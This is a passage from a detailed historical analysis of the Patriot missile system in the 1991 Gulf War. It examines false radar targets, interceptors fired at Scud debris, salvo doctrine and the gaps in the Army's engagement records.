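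The count of 20 comes from the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Scud Ballistic Missiles* (2000), which includes the chapters on Scud attacks and false targets. An office that investigated unexplained illnesses among Gulf War veterans wrote the review, mainly to establish where Scuds had landed and whether any had carried chemical weapons.

Its investigators worked from hundreds of pages of unit logs, messages and published accounts. Many of the entries were third-hand, and some came from loose pages that the investigators could not trace to a unit. Some of the most reliable sources remained classified, but the investigators used them in reaching their conclusions. The count covers what the military called the Kuwait theater of operations, which in the review includes Riyadh, eastern and northern Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar, but not Israel or Turkey.

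The investigators also checked an older list that had led some veterans to accuse the Pentagon of hiding Scud attacks. A junior officer at an armed forces records centre had compiled it from wartime reports and, not knowing which were correct, had included every version. The list had 179 entries and a total of 344 missiles. In the Department of Defense's *Analysis of CURR Scud Incident List* (CURR was the centre's abbreviation), the investigators sorted the reported missiles as follows:

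| Classification | Reported missiles |
|---|---|
| Real Scuds, counted once | 46 |
| Clear repeats of real attacks | 202 |
| Likely repeats | 30 |
| Extra missiles wrongly added to real attacks | 33 |
| False Patriot targets | 27 |
| No matching event | 6 |

The 27 false targets are consistent with the count of 20 because some reports describe the same event. Eight of the entries for 18 January repeat the claimed interception at Dhahran, with different times and places. One places it at King Fahd airport, and another gives a time taken from the next morning's briefing.

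Removing these repeats and adding the incidents in the review's attack tables gives a rough count of false targets for each day. The total is 19, one short of the official count.

| Date | Real Scuds in the theater | False targets, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | 0 | 7 |
| 19 January | 0 | 0 |
| 20 January | 2 | 6 |
| 21 January | 7 | 0 |
| 22 January | 6 | 3 |
| 23 January | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

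Twelve of the 19 false targets come from two entries of six missiles each. One is for Dhahran on 18 January. Iraq was firing real Scuds at Israel that night, and one log listed missiles heading for Israel and possibly Dhahran, so the clerks may have confused those missiles with an attack on Dhahran. According to the other entry, Patriots at Riyadh destroyed five missiles early on 20 January and a sixth hit a tent. The investigators thought these were probably false targets but could not confirm it.

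On the morning of 22 January, Iraq fired three Scuds towards Dhahran. Department of Defense investigators found that some chronologies added a fourth, which was actually radar interference that drew two interceptors. That evening, a battery at King Khalid Military City claimed to have destroyed a warhead. One source noted that there had been no warning before the target appeared, and another suspected a software glitch.

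On the night of 23 January, as Iraq attacked Dhahran and Riyadh, the battery at King Khalid Military City fired at one false target and batteries with the Army's VII Corps fired at two more, according to the Department of Defense. The crews knew that real Scuds were in the air, which must have made a false track especially hard to doubt. The press treated the firing at King Khalid Military City as another success. Human Rights Watch cites a report of a missile destroyed over the nearby military base at Hafr al-Batin, three weeks before Iraq first fired at that area.

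### Accidental launches at Riyadh and a rumour from the Gulf coast

During the war, the Saudi Press Agency quoted a source in the joint American-Saudi command as saying that a technical error had accidentally fired two Patriots at Riyadh. The Los Angeles Times' *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent* called this "a peculiar occurrence" and raised the question of why a Saudi agency was commenting on an American weapon.

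The two missiles may have been fired during the supposed attack on Riyadh early on 20 January. The timing is plausible, since the article appeared just after the first real attack on the city. But the article doesn't date the accident, the log entry reports six targets, and "technical error" could mean a launcher fault as well as a false track. The statement is good evidence that two interceptors were launched by mistake, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

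The same article reported a rumour of two further successes. A British officer said he had heard at an intelligence briefing that Patriots had shot down two Scuds over a Gulf port early on 18 January, and that "a cheer went up". An American who lived near the Ras Tannurah refinery remembered waking at about 3:30 to what sounded like two booms. An Army spokesman had no information about any such launch. No Scud reached the Gulf states that day, so the reported successes were either more firing at false tracks or a garbled account of what had happened at Dhahran. The booms came almost an hour before the Dhahran launch and could have been aircraft.

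### How many interceptors the false tracks drew

Batteries fired either 22 or 24 interceptors at false targets. According to the Department of Defense, the figure of 22 comes from a secret assessment that a contractor wrote for the Army Missile Command in July 1991. The figure of 24 comes from the Defense Week article. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) uses the higher figure and describes these missiles as "launched at empty airspace". The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the cause.

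Either figure averages just over one interceptor per false target, which is probably misleading. The Army's history describes the computer firing PAC-2s less than two seconds apart, and two were fired at each of the false tracks at Dhahran on 18 and 22 January. If two was the usual number, the batteries fired at only 11 or 12 of the 20 false targets. This agrees with the review's statement that no missiles were fired at some false targets, although nobody has published a list of them.

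### Shrouds and new software

The Army kept stray signals out by putting makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars. It also changed the software, which corrected how the computer handled signals that still got in. Neither repair required a new radar, so the batteries could stay in service.

The Department of Defense found no evidence that any battery fired at a false target after 23 January, and presumed that the repairs were responsible. There is good reason to accept this, because the air campaign continued for another month with radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars still operating, and Iraq fired another 27 Scuds at the theater. Without a change to the batteries, more launches at false targets would almost certainly have followed.

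The dates do not show how much each repair contributed to ending the firings, because the review does not say when each battery received its shroud or new software, and many crews also changed to manual firing during the war. A false track that a crew chose not to fire on would have left much less trace in the logs than a launch. The evidence shows that the firing stopped, but some false tracks may have persisted. The 11th ADA Brigade's request for more research suggests that its officers did not regard the problem as solved.

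### False alarms from other warning sources

The 20 false detections are separate from the 60 or more false alarms, most of which came from misread satellite data. At least two of those alarms began when American forces picked up signals from a type of radar that Scud units used to track weather balloons. Space Command had also raised five false alarms between 25 and 30 December 1990, before the war began. Three of those five followed real Iraqi launches that turned out to be tests.

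A battery could not fire on an alarm without a track from its own radar, but people reported the same kind of convincing details after the alarms as they did after the launch on 18 January. After the warning at Dhahran on 17 January, reports mentioned confirmed impacts and recovered Scud fragments. The 807th Mobile Army Surgical Hospital's chronology describes 250 people walking down three flights of stairs in the dark that night and sitting in hot chemical suits for two hours. They learned after the war that the supposed Scuds on radar were returning B-52 bombers.

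The alarms became less frequent after the first eight days of the war. The investigators suggested that people had become better at judging the data or had changed their procedures. During those eight days, Patriot crews received frequent reports of attacks, so a new track on the screen would have seemed believable.

### How often a reported missile was real

The two counts give a rough measure of how far people could trust a report of a missile in those six days. If R is the number of real Scuds in the theater and F is the number of false detections, the proportion of real missiles is

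R / (R + F) = 19 / (19 + 20) = 0.49

About half of the reported missiles were real. Before the first real attack on the evening of 20 January, there had been about 13 reports, all false. From then until the end of 23 January, there were 19 Scuds and six or seven false targets, so about three in four reports were real.

The result also depends on the two doubtful entries of six missiles each. If each entry described only one false target, the total would fall from 20 to about 10, and the proportion of real missiles would rise to 66 per cent.

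Another way to calculate the share of real Scuds is to count only the targets that batteries fired at. Batteries did not fire at four or more of the 19 Scuds, mostly because these were falling outside the defended areas, so they engaged at most 15. If they fired at 15 Scuds and 11 or 12 false targets, 56 to 58 per cent of the engaged targets were real Scuds.

A satellite warning could have improved these odds considerably. The actual rates are unknown, but suppose warnings preceded nine in ten real Scuds and, by coincidence, one in ten false tracks. Out of 19 Scuds and 20 false tracks, about 17 Scuds and two false tracks would then have come with a warning, so a track with a warning would have had a 90 per cent chance of being real. About two Scuds and 18 false tracks would have come without one, reducing the chance to 10 per cent for those tracks.

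These percentages only approximate what a crew saw on its screen. They count each real Scud once, although several batteries around Riyadh could have tracked the same one, so real tracks were probably more common than calculated. False tracks may also have been undercounted, because an operator could have deleted one without anyone recording it. The count excludes Israel and Turkey and relies on logs that often contradicted one another. It also leaves out tracks on falling pieces of real Scuds, although batteries fired more interceptors at those than at false tracks from stray signals.

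## Debris and salvos: why one Scud drew several interceptors

A battery that fired at a real Scud normally launched more than one interceptor, and other batteries nearby could fire at the same missile. The total for one Scud is

N = k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + …

with one term for each battery that fired. Here k is the number of tracks that the battery engaged, and s is the number of interceptors it launched at each track. An intact Scud within reach of one battery normally drew two interceptors, because k was 1 and s was 2. The total rose if the Scud broke up and appeared as several tracks, or if a second battery fired.

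### Two interceptors for each track

The US Army's standard procedure was to fire two Patriots at each attacking missile. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence journalist and reserve fighter pilot, told a congressional committee in *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War* (1992) that the automatic mode called for the second Patriot 3.5 seconds after the first. He had interviewed members of a team of experts who studied the engagements in Israel during the war. Lewis and Postol, in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, also describe a standard pair but put the gap at about three seconds, while the Army's history says less than two. The Army kept changing the software, so each figure may be right for some part of the war.

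The reason for firing two is simple probability. If each interceptor has the same chance p of destroying the target, and one interceptor's result has no effect on another's, the chance that at least one of n interceptors succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each interceptor independently has a probability p of success, the chance that all n miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 50 per cent, one interceptor succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75 per cent of the time. A third adds only about 13 percentage points and a fourth about 6, so two is a reasonable compromise between safety and cost.

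Postol used the formula in reverse to test the Army's claim that Patriot had stopped 80 per cent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia. To achieve that rate, each interceptor would have needed a 55 per cent chance of success if two were fired at each Scud, or about 42 per cent if three were fired.

### Why a second shot added less than the formula promises

The formula applies only if the shots are independent. Two Patriots fired at one Scud within a few seconds were not independent, because they relied on the same radar, track and fuse design. According to Pedatzur, the fuse suited closing speeds of up to about 2,100 metres per second, but a Patriot and a Scud approached each other at 3,500 or more at a height of 12 kilometres. An interceptor could therefore explode after the warhead had gone past. If the first interceptor exploded too late, the second was likely to do the same.

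Both interceptors also had to contend with the warhead's motion. The Israeli team found that it began to tumble near the end of its flight and swerved with accelerations of up to 8 g, eight times the acceleration due to gravity. At 8 g, a warhead moves about 10 metres sideways in half a second (½at²). Postol thought that a Patriot's pellets became increasingly unlikely to hit once the explosion was more than 5 to 10 metres from the warhead. A swerving Scud was therefore harder for both interceptors to hit than one that fell smoothly.

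Suppose, for illustration, that half of all Scuds are easy to hit, so that each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of success for one shot is then 50 per cent.

| Interceptors fired | Chance of success if every Scud is equally hard | Chance of success if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
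| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |

In the mixed case, most of the extra interceptors go toward Scuds that the first has already stopped or that none is likely to stop.

A hit by the first Patriot could also make the second one miss. Simon (1996), in *The Patriot Missile. Performance in the Gulf War Reviewed*, quotes testimony from Peter Zimmerman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Zimmerman argued that a hit would probably throw the Scud so far off its path that the second Patriot would not explode near it. This second miss would not harm the defence, but with two Patriots fired at each Scud, about half of the interceptors would miss even if every Scud were hit.

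### Together, in sequence, or after a look

A battery can fire two interceptors together or a short time apart. It can also fire one, assess the result and fire another only if the first has failed, which soldiers call shoot-look-shoot. The Department of the Army's 1987 manual has abbreviations that appear to stand for all three methods. The battalion sent a method of fire with each engagement order, and its display showed an alert if the battery chose a different one.

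Shoot-look-shoot uses the fewest interceptors. With a 50 per cent chance per shot and a limit of two, a battery would fire an average of 1.5 interceptors per target, instead of the 2 in a salvo, with the same chance of success. But the battery needs time after the first shot to see whether it hit, and a Scud left almost none.

Suppose that two interceptors climb the same path, Δt seconds apart, towards a Scud coming straight down it. If the Scud's speed is v and the interceptors' speed is u, the time between the two encounters is

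t = uΔt/(u + v)

and the Scud falls a distance vt between them. Pedatzur gives speeds of about 2.1 kilometres per second for the Scud and 1.5 for the Patriot at 12 kilometres. With a gap of 3.5 seconds between launches, the second encounter comes about 1.5 seconds after the first and 3 kilometres lower. Lewis and Postol reached a similar result when they reconstructed an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January from news video. They estimated that the first Patriot exploded at 11.5 kilometres and the second at about 9.5. Pedatzur says the procedure aimed for 12 kilometres and then 4 to 6, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 3.5 seconds. At those speeds, the gap would have had to be seven to nine seconds.

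Batteries therefore always fired the second interceptor without waiting to see whether the first had failed. In the Riyadh engagement, the first Patriot flew for 17 seconds before it exploded, and by then the second had been in the air for about 14 seconds.

Waiting for the result of the first attempt would have left time for only one very late shot. In what appears to be the same engagement, Postol's frames show the Scud hitting the ground about 12.5 seconds after the first explosion. If the computer had needed three seconds to assess the result and launch again, nine or ten seconds would have remained. Postol also observed Patriots that exploded by accident soon after launch, having covered 0.9 kilometres in four seconds. At that acceleration, a new interceptor would have been only about 2 kilometres up after six seconds, with the Scud three or four seconds from the ground. The computer's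 set delay before recording a failure would have left even less time. Firing earlier would have allowed time to assess the result before firing again, but it would have shortened the roughly half a minute the crew had to decide.

Firing in sequence was therefore the practical choice, but it committed the battery to a second interceptor before anyone could know whether it was needed.

### One Scud, several tracks

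Al-Husseins that broke up on their way down started to do so at a height of 16 to 18 kilometres, according to the Israeli team. The main pieces were the warhead, the fuel tanks and the rocket motor. Crews called the result the "blossoming effect", and according to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, five incoming Scuds could look like fifteen on a radar screen. An interceptor hit sometimes had the same effect on a smaller scale, so even a successful shot could create new targets.

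Each piece that returned a steady signal could get its own track and place in the queue. The manual's sequence has no step for grouping tracks that came from the same missile, though the wartime software may have had its own rules for this. A large piece of fuel tank fell fast along an arc towards the same city as the warhead. If the computer classified it as a tactical ballistic missile, it was eligible for its own pair of interceptors.

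The timing suggests that these extra launches came late. An interceptor needed about 17 seconds to reach 12 kilometres, and a Scud at 2.1 kilometres per second covered about 36 kilometres in that time. The first two interceptors therefore left the ground while the Scud was far above the height at which it broke up, and they were already close to it when it did. Any launch at a piece of debris had to follow the break-up, so the new interceptor would have met its target only a few kilometres above the ground. A Scud that broke up higher than the Israeli figures indicate would have given the computer more time.

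On 24 January, the Israeli team discussed launching the first Patriot slightly earlier, to reach the Scud before it broke up. Debris used up many Patriots the next night, when Iraq fired seven missiles at Israel, six towards Tel Aviv and one towards Haifa. Pedatzur says that the radars identified each missile as three or four targets and that the batteries launched 27 Patriots. If they fired in pairs, they engaged 13 or 14 of the 21 to 28 tracks produced by the break-ups. The computers may therefore not have engaged a third to a half of the tracks, perhaps because those pieces were not heading for a defended place or had slowed too much to resemble a missile.

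The Army's history is more flattering about the night of 21 January in Riyadh, saying that crews "weeded through the radar clutter" and engaged every legitimate target. That may be true of the real Scuds, but crews could also have launched extra interceptors at debris. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* concluded that at least 45 per cent of all Patriot launches in the war were at debris or false targets.

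### Why the computer could not pick out the warhead

When a Scud broke up, all the pieces at first had almost the same position and speed. The warhead was the heaviest piece for its size, so air resistance slowed it least and it gradually drew ahead. If a fuel tank lost 100 metres per second more speed than the warhead every second, it would be only 50 metres behind after one second, but 1.25 kilometres behind after five. By then the warhead would be well below the height at which the first interceptor was supposed to meet it. The Israeli team eventually measured debris trails 4 to 10 kilometres long, which would have been easy to recognise but formed too late to help the interceptors already in flight.

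Postol describes the warhead as "stealthy" compared with the Scud's tanks, meaning that it reflected less of the radar's energy. A computer that prioritised the strongest return would have tended to follow a tank rather than the warhead.

Pedatzur reports that as a Scud began to disintegrate, its radar image seemed to stretch, and the radar lost its lock for two or three tenths of a second. A Scud fell about half a kilometre in that time. When the radar locked on again, it was following the tail end of the warhead or the back part of the missile.

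This finding comes from the few recorders that the Israelis attached to batteries, which captured at most two or three of 17 engagements. The recordings are better evidence of those engagements than a crew's memory, but there are too few to show how often the fault occurred. Pedatzur was also reporting what unnamed Israeli officials had told him.

Some of Postol's video frames fit the same explanation. They show the warhead leading a cloud of debris over Riyadh, with a second bright spot 50 to 70 metres to one side. One thirtieth of a second later, a Patriot exploded at the second spot. The warhead came out of the fireball and detonated on the ground. Postol inferred that the interceptor had homed on a piece of fuel tank.

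Robert Stein, a vice president of Raytheon, later challenged this kind of inference with Kantelis and Zimmerman in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"* (1999). They point out that nobody had established what produced the moving lights in the videos, and argue that a flat picture can mislead when two missiles cross at an angle. Both objections weaken the identification of a tank fragment in one clip. They do much less to weaken the broader claim that the system confused debris with warheads, because the Israeli team had also filmed the radar screens inside the batteries.

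Firing at several pieces made some sense because the computer could not identify the warhead. If three tracks looked alike and a battery fired at only one, it would fire at the wrong piece two times out of three. Friedman, quoted by Frontline, says a battery had to fire four interceptors at a broken-up Scud to be sure of sending two at the warhead section. That is enough for two candidate pieces, at two interceptors each. Four pieces would require eight interceptors, a quarter of what the battery's launchers could hold.

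### Interceptors that dived into the ground

Some Patriots never went near a Scud or its debris. According to Pedatzur, four hit the ground in Israel during the war, and those that fell on the night of 25 January damaged property. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army blamed such damage on Scuds that the Patriots had missed. An ABC cameraman had filmed what happened, and an Israeli defence spokesman acknowledged to the network that Patriots had caused the damage.

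Postol had videos of three of the interceptor impacts in Tel Aviv. Two interceptors flew low, flat paths into the ground. The third climbed at about 45 degrees, turned almost completely around and dived. Clips from Dhahran and Riyadh show very similar flights, including one at Dhahran in which a Patriot climbed, turned through about 140 degrees and dived.

Postol inferred from this that errors in Patriot's software, rather than operator mistakes, had probably caused the impacts. The similar paths suggested a common cause in both countries. Postol added that Stein, the Israeli army's chief spokesman and the air-defence personnel Pedatzur had interviewed all agreed that the batteries in Tel Aviv were still in automatic mode on 25 January.

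The argument against operator error is strong even without the point about automatic mode, because the computer steers the interceptor in both modes. An operator who chose a poor target or fired late would not have turned the missile around. The argument for a software fault is weaker, because a faulty part in the interceptors or a broken radio link could also produce similar flights in two countries. Postol himself suggested that lost guidance signals might explain the Patriots that exploded soon after launch, and thought one or two others had suffered motor failures.

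Pedatzur's sources blamed a defective "safe and arm" mechanism, the part that should make a stray interceptor destroy itself. This explains why the missiles were still whole when they hit the ground, but not why they turned towards it, so both explanations could be true of the same missile. After the Israelis discovered the defect, they banned launches that would lead to low-altitude interceptions. If some of the flat, descending flights came from late launches at debris, the ban would have reduced both problems. However, no published evidence links a particular dive to a piece of debris.

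Charles Zraket, a former president of the defence research company MITRE, testified at the same hearing as Postol and Pedatzur. In the testimony that Simon quotes, he called their methods scientifically invalid and said they had offered no substantive analysis of Saudi Arabia, where the deployment, the crews' training and the engagements had been quite different. The objection about Saudi Arabia applies well to Pedatzur, whose evidence all came from Israel, but less to Postol, who had examined ten to twelve engagements there. Zraket and Stein were mainly defending Patriot's success rate, and even a video too crude to measure how far an explosion was from a warhead can show clearly that a missile flew into the ground.

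### When two batteries could reach the same Scud

Each battery defended a small area, so the Army and the Israelis placed several around a large city. Four of the six batteries in Israel went to the Tel Aviv area and two to Haifa. A Scud heading for the middle of Tel Aviv could threaten places that more than one battery was defending.

The manual makes the battalion responsible for preventing duplicated fire. The battalion's computer compares the batteries that can reach a target and names the best placed as primary and the next best as secondary, with some preference for a battery that has more missiles left. It orders the primary battery to engage and, at the same time, tells the other batteries tracking the target to cease fire on it.

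For this to work, the battalion's computer has to match the batteries' tracks correctly, but the positions they report for the same object can differ if a crew has aligned its radar badly. Matching was harder when a Scud broke up. If the computer paired one battery's track on the warhead with another battery's track on a fuel tank, a cease-fire instruction could stop fire at the wrong piece and leave both batteries firing at the other piece.

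The instruction also has to arrive in time. Two neighbouring batteries would have calculated nearly the same launch time, and each could have launched both interceptors within four seconds. If jamming or a move cut off the battalion, batteries could exchange tracks and engagement decisions directly. But each battery kept its own queue, and the battalion's computer had no information about what was in it. A battery could also engage a missile without the battalion's help. If batteries in the Gulf did fire independently, the main safeguard against duplicate engagements would have been weak when decisions were fastest.

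The evidence that more than one battery fired at the same Scud is indirect. According to the GAO, the Army kept a spreadsheet listing the Patriot "unit or units" that had engaged each Scud, so its compilers at least allowed for more than one. According to the House committee's account, operators sometimes reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. This could have happened because two batteries claimed the same Scud or because one battery counted several pieces of it.

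The news videos suggest that batteries did not usually duplicate each other's fire. Lewis and Postol analysed 33 attempts to intercept Scuds in 18 engagements, with one to four in each and an average of just under two. If two batteries had regularly fired a pair at every Scud, most engagements would have had four. The cameras missed parts of some engagements, so the true average was probably higher.

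The 27 launches on 25 January could be explained by debris or by two batteries firing at the same Scuds. If two batteries had each fired two interceptors at each of seven intact Scuds, they would have launched 28. Pedatzur attributes the total to debris, and the recordings of the radar screens make this the better explanation, but some duplication could have contributed. The Army's assessment cannot settle the question because the GAO found that it did not fully account for the number of Patriots fired.

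### A worked example

In this invented example, a Scud is falling towards a city that batteries A and B both defend, and each battery fires two interceptors at every track it engages. If the Scud breaks up, it appears as three tracks: the warhead, a fuel tank and the motor. All three threaten places that A defends, but only the warhead and the tank threaten places that B defends.

| Situation | Fired by A | Fired by B | Total |
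|---|---|---|---|
| Intact Scud, only A fires | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Intact Scud, both fire | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Broken-up Scud, only A fires | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Broken-up Scud, both fire | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Broken-up Scud, the battalion stops B's fire at the warhead only | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In the worst case, the batteries fire ten interceptors at one Scud, four at the warhead and six at debris. Better coordination could save the four fired by battery B. Firing one interceptor at each track instead of two would save five, but it would also halve the number fired at the warhead. Ignoring the debris would be the most useful change, because it would save six and still send four at the warhead.

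The extra launches would also have used up the stock quickly. If battery A had 16 PAC-2 interceptors, about an even share of the January supply, it could engage eight intact Scuds with two interceptors each. If the Scuds broke up and drew six each, it would have four left for the third.

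## How many missiles were fired, and at what

Patriot batteries launched 158 interceptors during the war. By the usual published count, they fired about 24 when there was no target and about 47 at debris from Scuds that had broken up, which leaves about 87 fired at the Scuds themselves.

| Launched at | Interceptors | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sky | about 24 | 15% |
| Scud debris | about 47 | 30% |
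| Scuds | about 87 | 55% |
| Total | 158 | 100% |

Patriot batteries fired 71 missiles, or 44.9 per cent of the total, at empty sky and debris. The House Committee on Government Operations reported nearly the same share, "at least 45 percent". The history of PAC-2 in *Lessons from Army System Developments* (Lucas and Rhoades, 2004), a collection of case studies of Army weapons, gives a total of 159 launches, but one extra missile barely changes the shares.

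### Where the numbers came from

The breakdown comes from Joseph Lovece's article in Defense Week of 28 September 1992, which also reported the Army's explanation of the stray radio signals. In Lewis and Postol's summary of the article, the figure of 87 launches at Scuds is what remains after subtracting 24 and 47 from 158. Nobody seems to have counted those launches directly, so the 87 would include any shots at debris that Lovece's source overlooked.

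The House committee's percentage probably came from Lovece's figures or the Army data behind them, rather than from a separate count. Its subcommittee's staff finished their report in October 1992, a few weeks after the article appeared. They had read several classified Army assessments and could have made their own count, but their percentage matches Lovece's figures suspiciously closely. The other known count of launches at empty sky is 22. Combined with 47 shots at debris, that would give 43.7 per cent, which is below the committee's figure of at least 45.

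The figure of 22 is more useful as a check. The Department of Defense found it in one report, and an official gave the number as 24 in another. Two tallies this close are fairly good evidence, even though both must have relied on Army records. The 47 shots at debris have no comparable second tally. The Army also said at first that Patriots had engaged 47 Scuds, so someone could have confused the two figures. There is no sign that anyone did, but the debris figure calls for some caution because it reached the public through one newspaper article.

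### Interceptors per Scud

Dividing the launches by the 44 to 47 Scuds that Patriots engaged gives the following averages.

| Launches counted | Average if 44 Scuds | Average if 47 Scuds |
|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| The 134 at Scuds or their debris | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| The 87 at Scuds | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The lower total, Sullivan and colleagues' 44, includes one Scud that no Patriot was fired at, the one that hit the barracks near Dhahran. They counted it because the Army scored it as a failure of the Patriot system. Leaving it out raises the overall average to 3.7 and barely changes the average for the 87.

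Standard procedure was to fire two interceptors at each target, which would have used 88 to 94 on the Scuds engaged. The batteries launched 64 to 70 more than this. They fired 71 at debris or empty sky, so bad tracks alone could account for the whole excess. Duplicate fire by neighbouring batteries need not have added many launches, unless batteries fired only one interceptor at some other Scuds.

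This is a neat result, and perhaps too neat. Suppose that someone in the Army had the total of 158 and the 24 launches at empty sky, but no good record of which shots went at debris. The obvious shortcut would have been to allow two interceptors for each Scud and call the rest debris:

158 − 24 − (2 × 44) = 46

This is one short of the published 47. If the debris figure came from a calculation like this, the average of two missiles per Scud was an assumption and is not evidence of what the batteries did. The public record does not show how the Army arrived at 47. A count from engagement records could have given the same figure, because firing two missiles at each Scud was standard procedure.

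News video is the only check that does not begin with military paperwork, but it cannot confirm the lower average of two interceptors per Scud. Lewis and Postol counted 33 interception attempts in 18 engagements, or 1.8 each. Because a camera records any interceptor that explodes in view, whether the computer had aimed it at a warhead or a fuel tank, the right comparison is with the 134 launches at Scuds or debris, or about three per Scud. Either the cameras missed roughly four launches in ten or they happened to film engagements with fewer launches. The first is quite likely, since Lewis and Postol point out that broadcasters generally cut their footage to the most interesting parts.

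### Four in Israel and three in Saudi Arabia

In April 1992, Peter Zimmerman told Congress that batteries had launched an average of four Patriots at each Scud they engaged in Israel and three in Saudi Arabia. In the testimony that Simon quotes, he attributed the Israeli figure to standard firing doctrine and to early shots at debris and false targets.

Zimmerman's averages fit the total reasonably well. With 16 engagements in Israel and 28 in Saudi Arabia, they imply

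(16 × 4) + (28 × 3) = 148

which is ten short of 158, a gap that rounding could easily explain. The calculation also indicates that the 158 covers both countries. If all 158 had been launched in Saudi Arabia, the average there would have been between five and six.

His reasons do less to explain why Israel's average was higher. The known false tracks were in the Gulf theatre, so they would have raised the Saudi average. Debris certainly contributed in Israel on 25 January, when batteries launched 27 interceptors at seven Scuds, or 3.9 each. But if the average for the whole campaign was four, the other nine engagements must also have used about four interceptors each. Several of those came in February, after the batteries in Israel had changed their procedures to avoid firing at debris.

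Two batteries may sometimes have fired at the same Scud. In a note on their videos, Lewis and Postol mention a fourth attempt to intercept a single Scud at Tel Aviv on 11 February. Four of the six batteries in Israel stood around that city, and two of them firing a pair each would account for the four missiles. Some crews may also have continued to fire at debris. Alternatively, Zimmerman's average may describe the early nights better than the whole campaign. If batteries had fired only two missiles at each of the other nine Scuds, the Israeli total would have been 45 and the average 2.8.

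The average number of interceptors fired per missile in the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 would not be directly comparable with the 1991 figures. Patriot batteries now have a newer interceptor, PAC-3, which carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. They usually launch two interceptors at a ballistic missile, about four seconds apart. Other defensive systems also engaged Iranian missiles, so dividing Patriot launches by all incoming missiles would understate how many interceptors Patriot used against each missile it engaged. A fair comparison would need the number of missiles that Patriot batteries engaged, and would have to state whether the launches included shots at debris. A modern average of two would be comparable to the average based on the 87 launches at Scuds in 1991, while the average of 3.4 to 3.6 for all launches includes fire at bad tracks.

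### What the records can support

The total of 158 is the most reliable of these figures. Each interceptor fired left an empty canister that the battery had to replace, so a launch would have been hard to overlook or invent. The target of each launch is much harder to establish.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could say precisely how well Patriot had performed, because the Army had not collected performance data. The lack of data also makes the breakdown of launches less reliable. According to Lewis and Postol, digital recorders ran in only three of roughly 47 engagements. Hildreth's list of Army evidence for the Congressional Research Service includes recordings from Tel Aviv on 9, 11 and 19 February, which are probably the same three. The first was made more than two weeks after the last known launch at a false track, and two weeks after the night when batteries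 in Israel fired so heavily at debris.

The list has much less from the crucial days in January. It includes copies of displays from Riyadh and what seems to be a video of the screens at Dhahran, both from 21 January. The Department of Defense's records show no false targets that day.

Operators had to request printouts by hand, and Hildreth found printed track data for only about a fifth of the engagements in which the Army claimed to have destroyed a warhead. Operators' reports, or summaries of them, covered about a third of these engagements. The Army said it had relied on battalion reports for about a quarter of these claims, but its files contained such a report for only one engagement.

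Those fractions describe engagements the Army regarded as successes against real Scuds. Launches at false tracks may be even more poorly documented. Hildreth noted that the Army's assessment did not try to explain why the system had fired automatically at false targets, so its compilers had less reason to collect evidence about those launches.

An officer responsible for air-defence requirements compiled the spreadsheet that the Army used to summarise the engagements, largely from telephone calls to units in the Gulf, Army offices in the Pentagon and the Patriot project office. He told the GAO that he had wanted to keep himself and the Air Defense School informed during the war and had not tried to analyse or refine the data. Some entries had no supporting record. The spreadsheet would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular interceptor was fired at a warhead or a fuel tank.

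Even well-trained crews' memories were a weak substitute for recordings. Hildreth cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's radar tapes proved that officers on board were wrong about whether the aircraft had been climbing or descending. One operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times but remembered pressing the right one a few times. Most Patriot batteries had no tapes that could be used to correct such mistakes.

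### Assigning a launch to debris

An analyst with a good recording could identify debris by how quickly it slowed. But a printout shows a track at only one moment, so an analyst working from printouts would need at least two, some seconds apart, or one of a track that had already slowed noticeably.

Without track data, the analyst could compare the number of tracks a battery engaged with the number of Scuds the satellites detected. If one Scud arrived and the battery fired two interceptors at each of three tracks, at least two of those tracks were not the Scud's warhead, and at least four interceptors were fired at something else. This method produces a minimum because all three tracks could have been debris, which may be why the House committee wrote "at least". It also requires knowing which battery fired at which track. Otherwise, two batteries firing at the same warhead would look like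 one battery firing at a warhead and a piece of debris.

The counts also depend on whether a shot is classified by its target at launch or by where the interceptor exploded. If a Scud broke up after the interceptor was launched and the interceptor ended up following a fuel tank, the shot belongs with the 87 under the first rule and with the 47 under the second. The published breakdown does not specify which rule the Army used.

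Hildreth explains that the "probable kill" signal showed only that an interceptor had exploded near an object that the computer was tracking as a ballistic missile. That object could have been a warhead or a piece of debris, such as a fuel tank. The Army told congressional staff that its operators had learned to tell warheads from debris as the war went on, but Hildreth found that the Army's data did not demonstrate this. The 87 is therefore best read as the number of interceptors that were not obviously wasted, and fewer may have been heading for a warhead when they exploded.

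### Who could use a high or low count

Critics of Patriot could cite a high count of shots at debris as proof that the system could not tell a warhead from wreckage, while its defenders could cite the same count to explain why so many interceptors missed. Zimmerman explained the misses in a similar way, arguing that with four Patriots launched at each Scud over Israel and half of the Scuds intercepted, seven out of eight video clips would show a miss.

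The count also affects how effective each interceptor appears. The Army's final claim of a 59 per cent success rate amounts to about 26 of 44 Scuds. If that claim were right, the Army would have had one success for every six interceptors launched, or one for every 3.3 if only the 87 launched at Scuds are counted. Reclassifying a failed shot at a Scud as a shot at debris improves the second figure.

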